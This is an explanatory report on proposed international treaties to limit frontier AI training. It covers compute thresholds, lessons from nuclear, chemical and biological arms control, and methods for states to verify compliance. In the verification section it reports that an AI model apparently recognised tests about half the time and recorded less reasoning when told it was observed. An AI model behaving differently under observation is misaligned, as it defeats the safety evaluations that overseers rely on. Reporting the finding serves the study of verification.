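# Treaty designs for governing frontier AI development, and how states would verify them

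## What a treaty on frontier AI would have to settle

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Under a treaty on frontier AI, states would accept limits on that work and let others check that they comply. No such treaty is in force. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed several, and most start from a measurement of how much computing goes into a model.

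### Chips, compute and thresholds

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the data well. This process consists of arithmetic, which specialised chips do much faster than ordinary processors. The total number of operations is the model's training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

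A rough sum shows why nobody does this on a few machines. Take a training run of 10^25 FLOP and a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is about what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice. One chip would need nearly 800 years. Ten thousand of them, wired together in a data centre, would need about a month. (The H100 also serves as a yardstick: an "H100-equivalent" is a unit that counts AI chips by comparing their performance with one H100.)

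*Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, estimates that training compute has doubled roughly every six months for the past decade, an increase of about a millionfold. The Board, a group of independent scientists whose views are not those of the UN, considers compute one of the most promising things for outsiders to monitor. Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, chips are physical objects that a government can count or refuse to sell. They fill large buildings and draw a lot of power, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

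This is the reason for using a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. In domestic law, the EU's AI Act classes models above 10^25 FLOP as having "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26. People who draft treaties mostly want a lower threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and found thresholds of 10^21 FLOP in one by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10^23 in Tolga Bilge's, 10^24 in one by Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 in that of the campaign group PauseAI. The highest of these is ten thousand times the lowest. By the calculation above, a single H100 could pass the lowest threshold in about a month, so a rule set there would cover university departments.

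A compute threshold is also crude. It works as a first filter because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, but that pattern isn't guaranteed to hold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes laxer every year. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties review it annually, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on compute policy, suggest every couple of months. States rarely amend treaties that quickly, so someone must have the power to change the threshold without a new round of ratification.

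### Why a state would not simply restrain itself

A government worried about frontier AI could limit its own companies, but if its rivals carry on, it will fall behind economically and militarily, and the dangerous system may get built anyway. Scholefield and colleagues list this competitive pressure among the reasons researchers give for preferring international agreements to domestic rules. Two other reasons are that harms from AI cross borders and that the chip supply chain does too.

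Suppose two states can each hold back on frontier AI or press on. If each thinks the worst outcome is to hold back while the other presses on, and the best is to press on while the other holds back, both will press on, even if both would prefer that neither did. A promise to hold back doesn't fix this, because each state has a reason to break it, but a promise that the other side can check might. Agreement gets easier if governments come to believe that nobody could control the system that won the race, since they would then gain little by pressing on alone. Much of the disagreement about treaties is about whether anyone could control such a system.

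Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the United States might not need an agreement if it kept its lead through strong controls on chip exports and very strong security around model weights. It could then govern frontier AI by domestic law, at least for a while. Neither condition looks secure in late 2026. VOA reports that the United States licenses some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more recent chip than the H100. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. This is a podcast host's suspicion, not a documented theft, but to do without an agreement the United States would need security good enough to rule such theft out.

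### The case for a treaty and the case against

Most of the drafters are motivated by the fear of losing control, meaning that people build a system they can no longer correct or switch off. Scholefield and colleagues cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, to which 33 countries contributed, as saying that some experts think this could end in the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity". Other experts doubt that it is likely or close. Some people in the industry share the worry. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than people.

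Misuse is a different danger and calls for somewhat different rules. A user deliberately directs the system to help with something harmful, such as breaking into a power grid or making a biological weapon. The risk depends on who has access to a finished model, so a limit on training helps only indirectly, by keeping the most dangerous models from existing.

Another concern is that AI could lead to war. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns of an arms race in which states rush AI into military systems and drift towards direct confrontation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also conceded that the field still lacks concrete scenarios for how an AI error would start or widen a war, which weakens this argument.

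Two objections to a limit are that it would delay or forgo benefits, above all in medicine and science, and that the front-runner would surrender its lead. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, holds both. Common Dreams, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, quotes his essay of 30 November 2026, where he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. But he also urges legislation in the essay to slow development down, and when announcing the essay he said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. His objections count much less against a limit on pace that also applied to China than against a ban.

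The remaining objection is that a treaty one side secretly breaks may leave the honest side worse off than no treaty would. Scher and Thiergart find that most of the verification methods they survey need years of research first. They still conclude that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, because physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology. If they are right, the obstacle is less the technology than governments' reluctance to let foreigners into their data centres. The Board expects such reluctance. Even the location and capacity of a state's chips can reveal things the state would rather keep secret.

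### Six questions for any design

A treaty has to answer at least these:

- Who belongs? The founding members might be the United States and China alone, or every state that cares to sign. (Economists have modelled formally whether a broad membership or a small coalition achieves more.)
- What do the members restrict? They might agree that no company on their soil trains a model above 10^24 FLOP without a licence.
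- How do they know that the others comply? Verification means gathering evidence that shows whether a party is keeping a rule, for instance by sending inspectors to count the chips in a data centre.
- How does the treaty start, and how do latecomers join? Entry into force is the point at which a treaty binds its members; accession is the act by which a state joins a treaty that others have already concluded. Ten ratifications might bring the treaty into force, and an eleventh state might accede once it has declared its data centres.
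- What happens to a violator, or to a dangerous non-party, meaning a state that has not joined? Enforcement runs from loss of benefits to sanctions or force. Members might stop selling the offender advanced chips.
- How does a member leave, and when do the limits end? A state might have to give a year's notice. Some designs add a relaxation condition, which loosens or ends the limits once someone has met it: Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, in a proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review, would forbid the riskiest development only until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

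The answers constrain one another. A ban on large training runs gives a state that wants to cheat a reason to split the work among many modest sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each in Scher and Thiergart's example, so enforcing the ban can require inspectors in fairly small data centres. Restrictions also affect the terms of exit. A state that withdraws with ten thousand H100s still running could finish a 10^25 FLOP model in about a month, so thirty days' notice would give the others almost no time to respond.

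### Who checks whom

There are three basic models of verification. In the first, reciprocal verification, the parties inspect each other, and each accepts the same checks it may make on the others. Scher and Thiergart's report seems to be largely about how the United States and China could do this under a bilateral deal. In the second, the parties create a treaty body whose own staff inspect all of them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. In the third, each state checks only its own developers and reports the results to the others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes something close to the third model, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the firm that rents out the chips confirms the notice before granting access.

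National reporting is the cheapest and least intrusive of these, but it relies on the word of a government that may want to cheat. The Board warns that self-reporting by companies does not replace outside oversight, and this applies at least as much to states. Mutual inspection avoids that weakness but scales badly, since two parties would need two inspections, one in each direction, and fifty would need 2,450. An inspectorate avoids this multiplication, provided that rivals can agree on whom to trust with access.

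Designs can mix the models. Almost any design would let states use national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and intelligence), and some would add challenge inspections, which are held at short notice when one party suspects another of a violation.

### What Washington means by "Super Intelligence"

Some proposed treaties would ban superintelligence (ASI), which in the AI field means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Since September 2026, the US government has used nearly the same word with a much broader meaning.

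President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A week later he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that has federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications. For now only the name has changed. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives both terms the same meaning US law already gives artificial intelligence. That meaning includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, so it covers film recommenders as well as frontier models.

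The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory definition. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that only Congress can enact one. The order does not require the adviser to publish the proposal. Outside government, the new name has not caught on.

Readers can easily confuse two senses of "superintelligence". In a single VOA article from November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari calls for a ban on "artificial superintelligence", meaning a future system beyond human ability, while Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, by which he means the whole AI industry.

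### Where things stand in late 2026

No binding international rule limits how large or how capable a model a developer may train. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for large models but sets no such limit. In the United States, the main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team that tests those controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. IANS reports that it creates no enforceable federal requirement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence, as the field uses the term, but it has not become law.

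Agreements between states are just as weak. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary exchanges that reduce uncertainty without limiting what a state may build. A French-led declaration that Canada joined in November promises early warning of serious incidents, but Global News describes it as non-binding in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* In July, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement founding the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), China presents the organization as a vehicle for cooperation and global governance, which falls short of a cap on training.

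Two kinds of online claim suggest otherwise. The first concerns a real treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 under headlines such as JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit frontier development. The second kind is false. A page on Technology & Policy Insights, a website with no established reputation, describes a "Global AI Safety Treaty" in force since 1 March 2026 with 68 member states. Another page on the same site, *2026 Global AI Regulation Treaty Summit* (2026), says 114 nations were still finalising the "first binding global treaty" nine days later. No government or established news outlet supports either story. On 23 November, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI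 risks*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to set up a framework with independent oversight by the following year.

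## How earlier arms control treaties handled inspection, membership and exit

People who draft AI treaties borrow a good deal from arms control. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), studies of military AI draw on the INF and START treaties between Washington and Moscow and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Proposals for frontier AI also draw on nuclear safeguards and the agreements that protect the ozone layer.

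Thorough inspection does not guarantee that a treaty will last. The INF Treaty and New START had very detailed mutual inspections, and both have ended. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections and is still in force, even though the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale.

### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, six years after formal talks began. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and gave both sides three years to destroy the ones they had. They destroyed 2,692 in total. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846, more than twice the 846 destroyed by the United States.

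Inspectors started from what each side had declared. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes an exchange of data on the number, location and technical characteristics of every missile, updated every six months. In 1988 inspectors visited the declared sites to check the data. Others later watched missiles being destroyed, confirmed that closed bases had really closed, or made short-notice visits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives each side's quota for short-notice visits as 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then 10 a year for five more, a total of 185.

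The Soviet Union was still allowed to build a longer-range missile that had a stage resembling part of a banned one, and satellites could not reliably tell them apart. The United States therefore got the right to keep inspectors continuously at the gates of the factory in Votkinsk for up to 13 years. The Soviet Union likewise kept inspectors at an American plant that had made rocket motors for the Pershing missile.

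In May 1991 the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s, the missiles that had prompted the INF talks. The cover photograph of *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) shows an American captain and a Soviet colonel signing the inspection report together. Signing jointly made it hard for either government to dispute later what its team had seen.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, 18 years before the treaty itself. When the United States later accused Russia of breaking the ban, which Russia denied, the two countries could discuss the dispute in a joint commission but could no longer send inspectors. Inspections might not have settled it anyway, since they covered only declared and formerly declared sites. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces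 (INF) Treaty* (2019), Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw and gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed six months later. The U.S. Department of War's *U.S. Withdraws From Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) attributes the withdrawal to "sustained and repeated violations" by Russia.

### New START

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. A ceiling like this is harder to check than a ban, because inspectors have to count all the weapons to know whether a side is over the limit. Under the INF Treaty's ban, finding a single prohibited missile after 1991 would have proved a violation.

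The parties agreed on rules for counting weapons. Under the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, a missile's warhead count was the number of reentry vehicles (the cones that protect warheads on the way down) actually mounted on it, but a bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. Both sides knew the bomber figure was wrong but accepted it because they could check it. A new missile started to count when it first left the factory, and its owner had to report the departure within 48 hours, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

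Each side could also conduct 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a base, inspectors could count the reentry vehicles on one missile. The hosts could cover the vehicles but had to cover each one separately, so inspectors learned the number without seeing the design. Each side used all 18 of its inspections in the first year, and the U.S. Department of State counted more than 2,200 notifications in the treaty's early period.

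*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that START I, the 1991 predecessor of New START, kept inspectors at factory gates around the clock. It suggests that the parties dropped this from New START because it was expensive and because they trusted each other more by then. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In August 2022 Russia formally suspended them, complaining that travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty altogether.

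Russia then stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States withheld its own in response, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts. Each side had admitted the other's inspectors partly because it could send its own, so when one stopped cooperating, the other had a reason to stop too. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but for its last three years each could check the other's compliance only with its own satellites and intelligence.

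New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits informally for another year, but the US never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Trump wanted a better treaty, preferably one that included China. China refused to take part. The Los Angeles Times puts China's arsenal at over 600 warheads, up from 200 in 2020. A two-party treaty is simpler to negotiate, but it becomes less attractive to both parties as a third country catches up. In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no timetable or plans for arms control talks.

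### Nuclear safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 gives its roughly 190 members unequal duties. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons. The others promise not to acquire any. They must also declare their nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors check the declarations against what they find.

The IAEA's governing board has 35 seats. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 go to states with advanced nuclear technology, while the full membership elects the other 22, taking regional balance into account. If the board concludes that a state is breaking its obligations, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot impose sanctions itself.

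IAEA inspectors did not discover the secret nuclear work that Iran began in the late 1990s. An Iranian opposition group in exile revealed it in 2002, and the IAEA could then investigate and make an official finding. Security Council sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limits and extensive monitoring in return for relief. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran was complying when the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran cut back its own compliance as American sanctions tightened. Inspection had worked, but the deal still broke down because the United States changed its policy.

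Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks that so many states let in foreign inspectors, and accepted an unprecedented degree of outside control, because they feared nuclear war. He cites a remark attributed to President Kennedy that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Finke assumes that governments negotiating limits on AI would be about as frightened. Such fear does seem necessary for the negotiations to succeed, but Trump's opposition to anything that would "stifle" the industry suggests that the US government doesn't yet feel it.

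### Chemical weapons

Chemicals are a closer match for AI than missiles are, because the same substances and equipment can be used to make pesticides or weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members must declare their weapons and any civilian plants that handle listed chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends its own staff to inspect the declared sites and monitor the destruction of stockpiles. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last chemical weapons that any member had declared.

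Challenge inspections cover undeclared sites. Any member can demand an inspection of any other, and the accused state cannot refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 states, vote against it within 12 hours.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have ever demanded a challenge inspection. Wasil and colleagues credit the OPCW's authority to hold these inspections with a crucial role in the convention's effectiveness, but if they are right, it has worked only as a threat. A state that demands an inspection publicly accuses another government, may have to reveal how it got its information, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. It may also face a demand in return. The same risks would probably deter states from demanding challenge inspections under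 an AI treaty.

The OPCW has had little success against determined violators. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting and other rights in 2021, but Russia used its veto to shield Syria in the Security Council. The United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but as of 2024 the OPCW had not opened an official inspection because it found the evidence "insufficiently substantiated". Russia did lose its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council.

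### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but leaves members to monitor their own compliance. Since 1987, members have been expected to submit annual reports on laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. Wasil and colleagues count three full-time staff in the convention's support unit.

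The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians. From 1973 to 1991 it also ran Biopreparat, a secret programme that employed over 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments grasped the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek defected to the United States in 1992. Russian President Boris Yeltsin later admitted the violation.

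Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of verification, which is only partly convincing. Insiders and exiles also exposed the secret work in Iran, even though inspectors operated there, so it's doubtful that routine visits would have found Biopreparat, which hid behind civilian research. But the convention gave no one the right to investigate on site once the defectors had talked.

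In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also feared that inspectors would expose its companies' secrets. AI companies could easily raise the same two objections.

### Trade limits that draw states in

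A state can benefit from others' restraint without joining. Two treaties tried to make this expensive by restricting trade with non-parties.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 4 required members to stop importing those chemicals from non-parties and later to stop exporting to them. It also extended the import ban to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers, and it lost more with every new member. The drafters required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption before the Protocol could take effect, so that it would start with a large membership.

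The Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from trading the most dangerous chemicals with non-members, and since 2000 the ban has also covered a second list that includes chemicals with industrial uses. American chemical companies, worried about their exports, pressed the Senate to ratify, and the United States joined days before the convention took effect.

Membership grew in both cases. The Chemical Weapons Convention started with 87 members and has 193. Finke counts 197 ratifications of the Montreal Protocol and no withdrawals. But trade limits don't explain all of this growth. From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries to replace the ozone-destroying chemicals, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Manufacturers were also finding substitutes. The Biological Weapons Convention reached 189 parties with no comparable trade ban, presumably because members gave up so little by joining.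 Trade limits matter most for states that have something to lose by joining, and even some of those states, such as Egypt and North Korea, remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Treaty bodies can also offer benefits to attract members. The IAEA helps with civilian nuclear power, and the OPCW trains chemists and emergency responders. An AI treaty could likewise offer access to chips or safe models.

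Members of the Montreal Protocol can also vote by qualified majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member without fresh ratification. This matters for AI because a fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, by contrast decides everything by consensus. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used its seat there to hold up changes to the control lists, and the other members have no way to expel it.

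### How members leave

Finke surveyed the exit clauses of treaties on weapons and the environment. They set out how an unhappy member can leave, and some treaties have an expiry date, but he found none with criteria for deciding that the danger has passed and the whole treaty can end. He proposes such criteria for AI. The table below covers his main cases and adds the INF Treaty.

| Treaty | Term | Notice | Departures |
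|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at least | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | Three months | North Korea, disputed |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | United States, 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Unlimited | Six months | United States, 2019 |
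| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Unlimited | One year, after the first four | None |
| START I (1991) | 15 years, renewable | Six months | None |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | None, but Russia suspended participation |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year | None |

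(Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months; Article X of the treaty has three.)

Most of the arms control treaties share an exit clause that lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". New START required the departing state to describe those events but gave nobody the power to reject the description. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no state with nuclear weapons has signed, is stricter in that a member at war stays bound until the war is over.

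States can sometimes leave a treaty that has no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a member to leave if all the others consent, or if the treaty's nature implies a right to do so. It also lets a member invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, within narrow limits. Finke thinks that a non-party gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members in AI might count as such a change.

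North Korea gave notice under the NPT's withdrawal clause in 1993 and took it back before the notice period ended. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution against it. Many members have never recognised this withdrawal, and the United States still treats North Korea as a member in violation. The dispute over its status has had little practical effect, since North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. This sequence is worrying for an AI treaty because a state could build up the relevant technology as a member and leave when it is ready to use it.

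The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors and made leaving slow. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their largest warships and the size of individual ships and their guns. Finke considers the treaty relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had built yet. No member could leave before the end of 1936, and leaving required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. By then several members had violated the treaty, in spirit or outright. They had also put money into cruisers, whose numbers the treaty left largely unregulated. A cap on training compute would similarly push developers towards better algorithms.

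Japan's two years' notice still gave its rivals time to respond, because a new battleship took longer than that to build. Three months' notice, as in New START, would favor an AI developer that already had its chips in place, because other states would have little time to respond.

### What transfers to AI

AI chips are physical objects, like missiles, so the INF and New START sequence of declaration, first inspection and notice of every movement could work for them. But New START covered only several hundred missiles and bombers on each side, while companies buy AI chips by the million. It is encouraging that inspectors could count draped warheads, because this shows that rivals can agree on a way to count something without revealing its design.

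A chip's purpose is harder to tell than a missile's, because the same data centre can train a forbidden model, forecast the weather or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore have to check what the chips are doing as well as count them. The OPCW's inspections of private chemical plants are a better guide to this than visits to missile bases.

New START allowed eighteen inspections a year, or about one every three weeks across a whole country. That was adequate for arsenals that change slowly, but a month-long training run would usually fall between visits to any given site. New START did not include a permanent presence like the earlier one at Votkinsk, but that looks like the better model for large data centres.

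None of these treaties deals with copying. Inspectors who watched an SS-20 missile being destroyed knew it was gone, but a developer can delete a model's weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy on another drive. An AI treaty therefore depends far more on catching a violation before the training run ends, because nobody could be confident afterwards that every copy had been deleted.

Of the features of earlier treaties, enforcement is the least suited to an AI treaty. The IAEA and the OPCW both refer serious cases to the Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have a veto. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement could not count on the Council to act against either of them, or against a state that either chose to protect.

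## How states could check each other's AI development

A state can only prove a claim that somebody could, in principle, show to be false. An inspector can check the claim "this building contains 10,000 AI chips" by counting the chips, but she has no such test for "we develop AI responsibly." In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international dialogue on AI safety, released a paper on this problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims. It then discusses three ways of checking such claims, termed oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

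### Three claims a state might have to prove

If a treaty forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, each member has to show that nobody on its territory has carried one out. That claim covers every chip in the country, including chips the other members don't know about.

A treaty might instead restrict certain data centres to running approved models. Inspectors would know which buildings to look at, but the operator would have to keep proving that it was complying, since it could load a different model at any time.

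Members might instead let companies build what they like, as long as every model passes agreed tests before anyone uses it. Other members would then need to know that the company reported the results honestly and released the same model it tested.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper not yet peer reviewed, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing, either in known data centres or hidden elsewhere. Checking a claim about testing depends mostly on the first task, while checking a claim that no large training run took place depends mostly on the second.

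Some verification tools work for only one kind of claim. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company that builds such tools, asks governments and AI companies to decide which claims matter most so that engineers know what to build.

Inspectors cannot make claims about testing fully reliable, because the tests themselves may not show much. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. A model that behaves well only when observed would pass such tests. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) makes a similar point about weapons. It notes that inspectors could tell one Soviet missile from another by its radiation,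 but a model's weights give no outward sign of whether it would escalate a conflict.

A foreign examiner would also have few safety reports to start from. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety results with any release in the past year. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities or safety incidents to the government.

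### Proving that something did not happen

An inspector can confirm that a training run happened by checking its records, but to confirm that none happened, she has to account for all the computing power that could have been used for one.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides nearly 22 million H100-hours in 90 days, so a secret run of that size would use about a third of them and would be hard to hide. But a country with a million H100s has more than 2 billion H100-hours in the same period, and the same run would use only 0.32% of them. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of the country's computing.

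Operators would hand over a log of everything their chips did, and inspectors would re-run a random sample of the entries rather than all of them. If a third of the entries were false, a sample of ten would include no false entries only about 2% of the time. If 0.32% were false, inspectors would need to check about 930 entries for a 95% chance of finding a false one. These figures assume that re-running a false entry always exposes it, which is optimistic.

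### Showing compliance without showing everything else

When inspectors can see more, they also learn more about things unrelated to the treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and describes it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements it covers.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes what else a monitor could learn while checking whether a run stayed below a threshold. The number of chips, how they connect and how busy they are would show how fast a state can mobilise computing, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Even a series of summary reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an intelligence service combined them with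 satellite images and job advertisements. Better AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival could store the data and analyse it years later with better tools.

The article proposes "filterability" as a remedy. The monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and the inspected state could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. The article acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

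Stricter verification requires more intrusive inspections, so a treaty can't fully verify compliance and fully protect secrets, and governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

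### Oversight by people

Under oversight, people from a regulator, a treaty body or an independent firm examine AI development using documents, staff and access supplied by the company or state. Governments already do some of this at home. In an interview with The Indian Express, *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services for the public. But Chinese rules don't provide for an independent evaluator to stay inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Dario Amodei has proposed this arrangement for American companies, with evaluators given the same access as employees.

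An evaluator with an employee's access can answer almost any question about a model, including whether the company tested the version it released. But the evaluator also learns the company's most valuable methods and keeps that knowledge after the evaluation ends. American companies might give this access to an American evaluator, but they would be very unlikely to give it to a Chinese one.

Qualified examiners are scarce too. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no equivalent, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese ministries and agencies with a stake in evaluating frontier risks, none of them clearly in charge.

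Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology. A large secret training run would involve many engineers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, since success depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Their caution seems right, because the Soviet Union kept the scale of Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme, secret for 16 years.

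### Proofs that a rival can check

In proof-based methods, the developer provides evidence that an examiner can test by calculation. For example, a developer could save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector could then pick two consecutive copies, repeat the declared training steps from the earlier one, and check whether the result matches the later one. A match gives some assurance that this part of the developer's training log is true, and the check takes a fraction of the computation needed for the whole run.

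Inspectors who re-run part of a developer's computation face two technical problems. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so they need to know how large a difference can occur without cheating. A cheating state could design code and data to pass a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this among the unsolved research problems. Re-running also exposes the developer's code and data to whoever does it. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) names Amodo as one firm working on the method.

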